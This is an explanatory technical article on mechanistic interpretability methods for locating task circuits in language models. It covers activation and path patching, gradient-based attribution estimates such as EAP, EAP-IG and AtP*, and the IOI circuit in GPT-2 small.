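# Finding the part of a language model responsible for a task: subgraph attribution and atomic circuit tracing

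## A language model as a graph, and the effect of one part

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by studying its internal computation. They often pick one behaviour of a language model, such as ending a sentence with the right name, and look for the part of the network that produces it. They do this at two levels of detail. In subgraph attribution, they divide the model into large units, score each unit or connection for its contribution to a task, and keep those that matter. In atomic circuit tracing, they divide the computation into much smaller units and follow how each one affects the next, usually for a single prompt.

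*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) is a recent example of the coarser kind of work. It studies how Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, chooses between a short-term and a long-term option. The scoring picked out about 0.125% of the model's nodes, concentrated in layers 21 to 35. The study did not determine what smaller parts make up those nodes or what information passes between them.

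Both kinds of work represent the model as a graph. They also depend on a simple experiment in which researchers replace the value of one part, run the model again and see how the output changes.

### From transformer to graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Researchers in this area usually study GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI with 117 million parameters. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP).

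An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it matches a query vector against the key vectors at that position and the earlier ones to compute a weight for each. It then copies in a mixture of the value vectors from those positions, using these weights. The QK part of the head therefore determines which tokens it reads from, and the OV part determines what it copies. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately.

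Neither kind of unit overwrites the vector it works on. Each one adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write one layer's step as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of that layer's attention heads and $f_i^{l}$ is the output of its MLP layer. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token.

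Because every step is an addition, the input to any unit is the token's starting vector plus the output of every unit before it. Each head and each MLP layer is a node in the graph, and each term in a node's input sum is an edge from an earlier node. (A normalisation step rescales the total before it enters a unit, so the terms add exactly in the stream but their effects add only approximately.) Edges can skip layers, so a head in the second layer connects directly to a head in the twelfth. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the running code never computes these long connections separately; they follow from the additivity. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested all 28,512 possible edges between GPT-2's attention heads and selected 1,051 as statistically significant. The selected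 edges were often long, with a median span of five layers, against four for all eligible pairs.

GPT-2 small has 158 nodes in this scheme: the input, 144 heads, twelve MLP layers and the logits. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report 32,491 edges in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Each head takes three inputs (query, key and value), so every earlier node has three edges to it. The number of earlier nodes ranges from one (the input) for a first-layer head to 144 for a last-layer head, and the heads receive 31,320 edges in total. The MLP layers, with one input each, receive 1,014 edges, and the logits receive 157.

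The number of edges depends on how finely the model is divided. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a separate copy of each node for every token position, which gives GPT-2 small about 593,000 edges on sentences of one or two dozen tokens. Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, has more than 25 million. A subgraph is any subset of these nodes or edges that someone claims produces a behaviour. It is called a circuit in much of the literature.

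### A behaviour as a contrast between two prompts

To make a behaviour like "ending a sentence with the right name" precise enough to experiment on, researchers use a pair of matched prompts. The clean prompt calls for the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is the same except for a small change that removes or reverses the reason for the answer.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard example, indirect object identification (IOI). A clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". Hanna and colleagues corrupt the prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still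 use the task, and the latter again studies GPT-2 small.

The usual measure is the logit difference, $LD = \text{logit(Mary)} - \text{logit(John)}$. Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

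Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probability because the logits are nearly a linear function of the residual stream, to which each node adds its contribution. A node that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other nodes contribute, so a score in probabilities would partly reflect those nodes. Subtracting one logit from the other also cancels the effect of any node that raises the logits of names in general. On a corrupted prompt, however, the wrong answer may have the higher logit. Any damage that flattens the model's output will then move the logit difference up towards zero and look like recovery, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

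The choice of corrupted prompt determines which nodes the experiment can find. If Mary does the giving in the corrupted prompt, both the indirect object's name and its place in the sentence change, so the experiment can find nodes that carry either. If the two names at the start of the sentence also trade places, only the indirect object's name changes, and the experiment no longer finds nodes that carry only position. Neither corruption reveals nodes that respond the same way to the original and corrupted prompts, such as whatever makes the model expect a name at all.

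### Patching one node

Activation patching measures the effect of one node in four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every node's activation.
2. Do the same on the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the model on one of the prompts again, but when the computation reaches the chosen node, replace its activation with the saved one from the other prompt. Let the model compute everything downstream afresh.
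4. Compare the logit difference with those of the two unpatched runs.

The experiment can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the node is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and tests whether the node is sufficient to restore it. Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one and $z_v(x)$ the activation of node $v$ on $x$. Scaled by the gap between the two unpatched runs, the effects are

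$$\text{noising}(v) = \frac{LD(x) - LD\big(x \mid z_v \leftarrow z_v(x')\big)}{LD(x) - LD(x')}$$

$$\text{denoising}(v) = \frac{LD\big(x' \mid z_v \leftarrow z_v(x)\big) - LD(x')}{LD(x) - LD(x')}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it had as much effect as swapping the whole prompt. In an invented example, the clean run gives 3 and the corrupted run gives −1, a gap of 4. If restoring a node raises the corrupted run from −1 to 1, its denoising score is 2/4, or 0.5. If corrupting the same node lowers the clean run from 3 to 1, its noising score is also 0.5. The two scores match here because of the numbers chosen, but in a real model they can be far apart for the same node.

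Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a toy circuit in which nodes A and B feed node C, and only C feeds the output.

| How C works | Nodes that noising finds | Nodes that denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | A, B and C | C only |
| C needs either A or B | C only | A, B and C |

Restoring A alone has no effect if C needs both inputs, because B is still corrupted. Corrupting A alone also has no effect if C needs only one of them, because B still supplies the answer. Transformers contain both arrangements. Some heads depend on an earlier head's output, while others are redundant, including backup heads that contribute only when other heads fail.

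Denoising finds a cut across the circuit rather than every node in it, because the clean activation of a late node already reflects the output of every node upstream. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", using one head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and one neuron that turns the combination into the answer. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", so denoising finds the neuron and misses the head, while noising finds both.

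"Necessary" and "sufficient" are strong words for what these tests show. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that even if changing some components changes the behaviour, they may not be the mechanism, since other components might do equally well and the model might have managed without these. Testing in both directions strengthens the evidence but doesn't settle the question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook account, adds that a clean activation may simply clash with a corrupted context, and recommends testing on held-out prompts and patching unrelated states as controls. A high noising score seems to show only that, on these prompts and with the rest of the model intact, the behaviour degrades when this node carries the wrong information.

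### Patching one edge

Patching a node changes what every later node receives from it. Heimersheim and Nanda give two arrangements that patching node A cannot tell apart, because corrupting A hurts the output in both. In one, A acts on C only through B. In the other, A acts on C directly, while B also receives input from A and boosts the signal.

The sum in the residual stream offers a way out, because one can change a single term of it for a single reader. Hanna and colleagues write the input to node $v$ as

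$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big]$$

where $z_u$ is the output of an earlier node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 for an intact edge and 0 for a corrupted one. Setting one $i_{uv}$ to zero gives $v$ the corrupted version of $u$ while every other node still receives the normal one.

Wang and colleagues had introduced a slightly different form of this experiment under the name path patching. They run the model on both prompts and save the activations. In a third run, on the clean prompt, they give the sending head its corrupted activation, freeze all other heads at their clean activations, and record what the receiver computes. In a fourth run, they insert that recorded value at the receiver, run the later layers, and measure the logit difference. Because they freeze only the heads, a path they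 count as direct may pass through the MLP layers between two heads. In Hanna and colleagues' graph, each MLP layer is a node, so the same path is a chain of several edges. An edge between heads 5.5 and 8.6 may therefore refer to different paths in different papers.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. Their worked example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input. Written out in full, the output is

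$$f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. To test the claim that $f_1$ does not use the output of $f_0$, we replace only the innermost copy with another input $x'$ and compute $f_1(f_0(x') + x) + f_0(x) + x$. If the output stays the same, the claim holds for that pair of inputs.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested a well-known explanation of induction heads on a small two-layer model made only of attention heads, and found that it identifies real parts of the mechanism but misses most of the effect. Induction heads continue a repeated pattern by raising the probability of "B" after "A B … A". The explanation needs only a few paths. A previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head attends to tokens whose mark matches the current token. With only those paths intact, the explanation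 accounted for 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths through first-layer heads that read from the relevant tokens raised this to 48.6%.

### What to put in a node's place

Activations from a corrupted prompt are only one possible replacement, and the choice changes what the experiment measures.

| Replacement | What goes in | Question the researcher asks |
|---|---|---|
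| Zero | A vector of zeros | Does the model break if this node outputs nothing? |
| Mean | The node's average output over a reference set of prompts | Does the model need what varies in this node from prompt to prompt? |
| Corrupted prompt | The node's output on the matched, altered prompt | Does this node carry the information in which the two prompts differ? |
| Optimal constant | The one fixed value that does the least harm on the task | How well could the model do if this node carried no information about the prompt? |

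Replacing a node's output with zero is not neutral, because later nodes may rely on its average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeros and suspected this was the reason. They instead used the node's mean output over sentences with the same grammar as the IOI prompts but three unrelated names. This mean preserves the information that a head is outputting some name, but not which name it is or whether any name occurs twice.

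Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm that a replacement can do. It deletes what the node carried about the prompt, which is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also feed later nodes false or incoherent information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Their own method replaces the node's output with the constant

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\, L\big(M(X \mid z_v \leftarrow a),\, M(X)\big)$$

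that is, the fixed value that keeps the patched model's predictions as close as possible to the original's. For the median head or MLP layer on IOI, the loss under this constant was 11.1% of the loss under zeros, 33.0% of the loss under means and 88.9% of the loss under corrupted prompts. The optimal constant beats zeros and means by definition, so only the size of the gap is news, but it is a large gap. If Li and Janson are right about its cause, most of what zeros measure on this task is damage done by the zeros.

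The ranking of nodes changes less than their absolute scores. The rank correlation with scores from corrupted prompts was 0.907 for scores from the optimal constant, 0.825 for those from means, and 0.590 for those from zeros.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupted prompts for most purposes, and Arad and colleagues' shared task uses them to evaluate entries. But someone has to write the prompt pairs, and loosely defined behaviour may have no natural partner prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, keeps zeros as an option for that case. An older method creates the corruption automatically by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared it with swapping tokens in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They found that with slightly less noise than usual, the model could still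 recover the right answer, which leaves no contrast to measure.

Replacing activations with zeros sometimes works better than replacing them with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues tried to recover known circuits from two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from explicit algorithms. Their search recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with corrupted activations.

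### The IOI circuit, found by hand

In 2022 Wang and colleagues used these tools to work out how GPT-2 small does the IOI task. They believed this was the largest such attempt on a natural behaviour of a language model. They worked backwards from the logits, first finding the parts of the model that affect the logits directly, then the parts that affect those, and so on.

Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both numbered from zero) lowered the logit difference most. On average these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, Mary in the running example, and they copy whatever name they attend to. The researchers called them name movers. Corrupting two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference.

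Wang and colleagues then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Corrupting all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read from the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first. They mostly pass on the position of the first "John". Inverting only the position signal in the heads' output lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while inverting only the name signal lowered it to 1.77.

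Another round of patching, into the values of the S-inhibition heads, led to the heads that detect the repetition, and one more led to the heads that those depend on. The result was 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repeat |
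| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring the signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do the name movers' job when those are missing |

The model kept 87% of its logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside this set with its mean. But they left the MLP layers untouched, and removing every MLP layer after the first makes the model fail the task. The 26 heads therefore account for how attention routes the names in a model whose MLP layers are running normally.

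The account predicts that if the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, a second mention of Mary should make it rank John above Mary more often. With an extra sentence that repeats Mary, GPT-2 small ranked John higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, it did so in 0.4%. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit.

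Five months later, in April 2023, Conmy and colleagues described the manual procedure as choosing a behaviour and a measure, choosing the units, and then patching until only the parts that matter remain. They set out to automate the patching but left the choice of units to the researcher. That choice leads to the two levels of detail. One option is to keep heads and MLP layers whole and average over many prompts of one task. This gives a short list like the table above, in which each entry is a large component with a one-line description. The other is to break the activations into thousands of much smaller units, called features, and follow the active ones through a single prompt. This gives a more detailed graph, but only of how the model processes that prompt. Rai and colleagues note that "circuit" originally meant a graph of features, and that researchers later extended the term to whole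 components.

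## Estimating effects from gradients

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every node or edge. Patching the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs takes about 32 million passes. The count is much higher when each neuron at each token is a separate node. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion such nodes in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At one pass per second, patching them all for a single prompt pair would take about 85 years.

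Researchers therefore estimate most effects from gradients and keep exact patching for a short list.

### One backward pass for every node

A gradient measures how fast one number changes as others change. After a forward pass through a network, a single backward pass computes the gradient of the logit difference with respect to every activation. Neel Nanda proposed using these gradients to estimate the effects of patching, and called the method attribution patching.

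Let $LD(z)$ be the logit difference on the clean prompt when one node has activation $z$. If $z$ is the node's clean activation and $z'$ its corrupted one, exact patching measures $LD(z') - LD(z)$. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve $LD$ by its tangent at $z$:

$$LD(z') - LD(z) \approx (z' - z)^\top \nabla_z LD(z)$$

Two forward passes, one per prompt, give $z' - z$, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives the gradient. These three passes are enough to score every node in the model, with one dot product per node. If corruption changes a node's activation by (−2, 1) and the gradient there is (0.5, −0.2), the score is −1.2, which means that corrupting this node should lower the logit difference by about 1.2.

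The same approach works for edges. Corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ adds $z'_u - z_u$ to the input of $v$, so the score uses the gradient there:

$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_{\text{input}_v} LD(x)$$

This is edge attribution patching (EAP), and it too takes three passes per prompt pair. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that EAP identified circuits better and much faster than the automated search of Conmy and colleagues. The result surprised them, because the search measures the effect of patching each edge, which EAP only approximates. They recommend running EAP first to discard most edges and then running the exact search on the rest. But matching a known circuit is only a weak test of whether the scores are accurate. Hanna and colleagues report that Syed and colleagues also found that EAP estimated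 the exact effects quite poorly.

### A flat slope at the clean prompt

The estimate can fail even for a simple function like $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises until $x = 1$ and is flat after that. Suppose the clean value is $x = 3$ and the corrupted value is $x = 0$. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. But the slope at 3 is 0, so the estimate is $(0 - 3) \times 0 = 0$. If we start from the corrupted value instead, the slope is 1 and the estimate has size 3, which is too large.

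Similarly, when an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to its query barely moves that weight, but a full swap may move all of it. The choice of measure can also cause the problem. Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's whole output distribution moves from the clean one. On the clean prompt this distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every edge and EAP cannot rank them.

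Averaging the slope over the whole path from one value to the other solves the problem for $f$:

$$f(x') - f(x) = (x' - x) \int_0^1 f'\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 3, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying by −3 gives −1, which is exactly right. This technique, integrated gradients, already existed as a way to score a network's inputs. Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG:

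$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\text{input}_v} LD\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the token vectors that enter the model for the clean and corrupted prompts. They use $m = 5$ steps, each with its own forward and backward pass.

Five steps sample the slope at only a few points. In the example, these are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 only at the first point, so the estimated effect has size 0.6. With two steps, at 1.5 and 3, the estimate is 0 again. Hanna and colleagues found a similar threshold in GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Two steps produced a subgraph that failed to reproduce the model's behaviour, but three or more worked well.

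More steps would not make EAP-IG exact, because it moves the whole prompt along the path and so changes every activation together, whereas exact patching changes only one edge. This may explain some mixed results from six tasks on GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores on every task, always higher than EAP's. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and any difference between the two methods' errors was tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP was closer to the exact order over the full ranking of edges, while EAP-IG did better among roughly the top 50, which matter most for building a subgraph.

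On subject–verb agreement, for example, EAP missed the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, and its subgraphs failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG found that edge. On IOI, subgraphs that Hanna and colleagues built from exact scores soon kept more than 80% of the logit difference, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%.

A version of EAP-IG that takes less compute averages just two gradients, one from each prompt. EAP-IG outperformed it on only one of the six tasks, subject–verb agreement.

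### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues looked for nodes that exact patching ranks high and attribution patching ranks low. In the open model Pythia-12B, many of these were queries and keys whose corruption caused a large shift in attention. This fits the flat-slope problem, since queries and keys feed directly into the softmax that sets the attention weights.

Their method, AtP\*, deals with this by computing the softmax step exactly. It inserts the corrupted query or key, works out the new attention weights, and uses the gradient only from those weights onward:

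$$\big(\text{attn}_{\text{patched}} - \text{attn}_{\text{clean}}\big)^\top \nabla_{\text{attn}} LD$$

Doing this for all queries and keys costs less than two extra forward passes.

Cancelling effects can also hide an important node. Suppose a node raises the logit difference by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* counters this with GradDrop, which sets the gradient through one layer to zero, scores all the nodes, and repeats this for each layer. It then averages the absolute values of each node's scores, so a node hidden by cancellation in some runs can still get a high average from the others. GradDrop requires an extra backward pass for each layer of the model.

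On the Pythia-12B prompts that Kramár and colleagues plot, most of the improvement for attention nodes came from the softmax step. The evidence for cancellation is weaker. Of the three MLP nodes they highlight as recovered by GradDrop, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so its direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled. Overall, plain attribution patching needed fewer passes to find the most important nodes than the other fast methods they tried, and AtP\* needed fewer still.

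### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error arises in the rest of the network, well beyond the patched unit. They keep one more term of the Taylor expansion. If $M$ is the output measure, $a$ the activation and $\delta$ the change that patching makes to it, then

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \delta^\top \nabla M(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

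where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This matrix is far too large to write out, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$, which a second backward pass can supply. If $\delta$ is large, they split the change into $K$ smaller steps and correct each one, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

They compared the estimates with exact patching on 14 model-task pairs. The table gives some of the results. Each number is the average error on the five units with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

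| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow | 30.6 |
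| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too slow | 71.4 |

Unlike in EAP-IG, the integrated gradients here vary one head's activation at a time. For models of eight billion parameters or more, Zhang and Wang put the compute needed at about 25 GPU-days per task, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for a single correction.

The five-step correction removes most of the error on IOI in GPT-2 and Llama. It removes very little on factual recall, where the estimates for the most important units are still off by 40 to 50% of the range. On Gemma, the five-step correction and integrated gradients level off at almost the same error, although both should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller. This suggests that something other than the number of steps limits both methods. On IOI in Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the change in activation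 was too large for one second-order step.

Zhang and Wang also write that one correction cuts the error on attention heads by 72 to 90%, but in their table the error falls by more than 62% for only one of the 14 model-task pairs, Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than.

Zhang and Wang argue against local repairs by comparing curvatures. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction that used only the local curvature gave errors above 750%. They conclude that AtP\* is incomplete for the same reason, but they did not run it, because it scores units of a different size. AtP\* corrects the scores of queries and keys, where the softmax comes immediately next, while Zhang and Wang scored whole heads and MLP units, so both accounts could be right about their own units.

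The single correction also fails in a flat region. At $x = 3$, the slope and curvature of $\min(x, 1)$ are both zero, so the correction adds nothing.

The second-order term can also show which first-order estimates are likely to be inaccurate. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate and flag units with a high ratio. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the units whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all units, and only 36% of those had errors that large. On GPT-2's IOI task, correcting only the units flagged at a lower threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every unit, with 28% of the computation. Attribution patching ranks head 4.11, one of the flagged units, 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th, closer to its rank of 7th under exact patching.

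### Changing the backward pass, or doing without it

GIM, one of the methods in the table, addresses a different property of attention. A head's attention weights sum to one, so lowering the weight on one token raises the weight on others, which biases gradient scores. In Zhang and Wang's test, GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task pairs. They point out that GIM is designed to find edges that together preserve the model's behaviour, and a method can do that well while misestimating the effects of single heads.

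RelP has a similar aim. It keeps the difference between corrupted and clean activations but multiplies it by coefficients from relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output score back through the layers using rules specific to each kind of layer. Zhang and Wang credit RelP with improving the faithfulness of circuits, but they left it out of their table because it also works on units of a different size. Their results therefore don't show how well it estimates exact effects.

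*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents CD-T, a method that avoids the zero-gradient problem by not using gradients. CD-T splits a head's output into its mean over a reference set of prompts and its deviation from that mean, then carries the two parts through the network separately. At a linear layer, each part passes through the weights and takes a proportional share of the constant term. At the softmax, the deviation part gets the softmax of the terms that depend on it alone, and everything else goes to the other part. The head's score is the deviation part that reaches the output. Between two heads inside the network, the score is the size of the deviation part divided by the size of the other part, which loses the sign.

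Hsu and colleagues describe these equations as free of approximation, but the split does not always match the effect of patching. For example, when the softmax rule is applied to $\min(x, 1)$ with $x = 3$ and a mean of 2, the deviation from the mean is 1. Since $\min(1, 1) = 1$, the rule attributes the entire output to the deviation, even though replacing $x$ with the mean leaves the output at 1.

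They tested CD-T on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already found by hand: IOI, Greater-Than and completing Python documentation. CD-T's average ROC AUC was 97%, meaning a head from the manual circuit outranked a head from outside it about 97% of the time. CD-T took seconds, while Conmy and colleagues' search took hours. EAP was about as fast as CD-T and slightly less accurate on two of the tasks. CD-T was especially good at finding the negative and backup name movers in the IOI circuit. The accuracy figures measure agreement with human choices of heads, not how close each score was to the exact effect.

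### Scoring without a corrupted prompt

Every method so far compares the clean prompt with something else, either a corrupted prompt or a mean. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, propose a way to rank heads and MLP matrices from clean prompts alone, which they call spectral circuit analysis. They take gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations, in four steps:

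1. Collect 100 examples of a task and write five paraphrases of each.
2. Average the gradients over the paraphrases of each example, so that effects of wording tend to cancel.
3. For the attention heads of each layer, and separately for its MLP, find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the 100 gradients, using singular value decomposition.
4. Score each unit by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, and multiply by how consistently the gradients of that layer's heads or MLP agree across examples.

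The scoring needs no corrupted prompt, but it still needs a contrast. For IOI, the gradient is taken of the logit difference between the right and wrong names, so the researcher has to specify both. Zhang and colleagues still used corrupted prompts to evaluate the rankings.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten heads ranked highest by spectral analysis all belonged to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, as did EAP-IG's top ten. Over the full ranking, spectral analysis had an average precision of 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for EAP and its variants and about 0.18 for chance. It ranked the name movers near the top but missed many of the induction and duplicate-token heads that the EAP methods found. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted heads in ranked order, spectral analysis did about as well as EAP on most of their twelve tasks. On three tasks, they had to corrupt 20 to 40 heads from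 the spectral ranking to do about four fifths of the damage of corrupting every head, compared with 5 to 15 from the EAP-IG rankings.

The paper tests the method only on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and the method's scores are not in units of logit difference, so they can't be compared individually with exact effects. The method also seems vulnerable to the flat-slope problem, because every gradient comes from a prompt on which the model already behaves as usual. If the model is at $x = 3$ on all five paraphrases, all five slopes are zero.

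### What still takes an intervention

Kramár and colleagues patch nodes in order of their attribution scores, starting with the largest, to measure each node's effect exactly. This exposes nodes with inflated scores. Missed nodes are harder to find because a node with a score near zero may never be patched individually. They therefore patch random subsets of the remaining nodes and use the results to put a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be.

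Even exact scores for single heads can miss the effect the heads have together. Suppose two heads each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model's output is $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$. The heads are redundant, so exact patching gives each a score of 0, as does attribution patching, but corrupting both lowers the output from 1 to 0. EAP-IG would do better here because it moves both heads together. With enough steps, it gives each head an effect of size 0.5. This may be part of the reason it finds good subgraphs without estimating single effects any better.

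But EAP-IG would give the same two scores if the output were $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, where the heads are independent and losing either one halves the output. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to corrupt each head alone and then both together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads to test, not counting larger groups.

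## Choosing a set of components that work together

Researchers usually rank the nodes and keep the top ones as the subgraph. This assumes that individual effects add up. For example, if corrupting one head lowers the logit difference by 1 and corrupting another lowers it by 1.5, corrupting both should lower it by 2.5. The assumption fails when heads duplicate each other or depend on each other.

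### Three toy gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, shows both failures in a one-layer toy transformer. Two attention heads, A and B, each output 1, and a final function turns their sum $x$ into the model's output. Removing a head sets its output to 0. The final function uses ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In the ADDER gate, B outputs 1.5 instead of 1.

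| Gate | Final function | Output with both heads | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Sum of the two | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER | $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| AND | $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OR | $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the ADDER gate fits the assumption. In the AND gate, each head gets credit for the whole output, so the individual effects add up to twice the joint effect. The OR gate is the redundant pair described earlier, so a researcher who keeps only high-scoring heads would discard both and lose the behaviour.

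The interaction between two heads is their joint effect minus the sum of their individual effects. It is −1 for the AND gate, 1 for the OR gate and 0 for the ADDER. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, extend this to a set $C$ of any size:

$$LD(\varnothing) - LD(C) = \sum_{v \in C} \big[LD(\varnothing) - LD(\{v\})\big] + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T)$$

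Here $LD(C)$ is the logit difference on the clean prompt after corrupting every node in $C$, and $I(T)$ is the interaction of the group $T$ as a whole, beyond what its smaller subgroups explain. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have more than 67 million such terms. Measuring their total takes only one more run, with all 26 heads corrupted. Choosing which set to measure is hard because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets.

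The interactions in GPT-2 small are large enough that corrupting more heads can do less damage. On IOI, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, while corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68.

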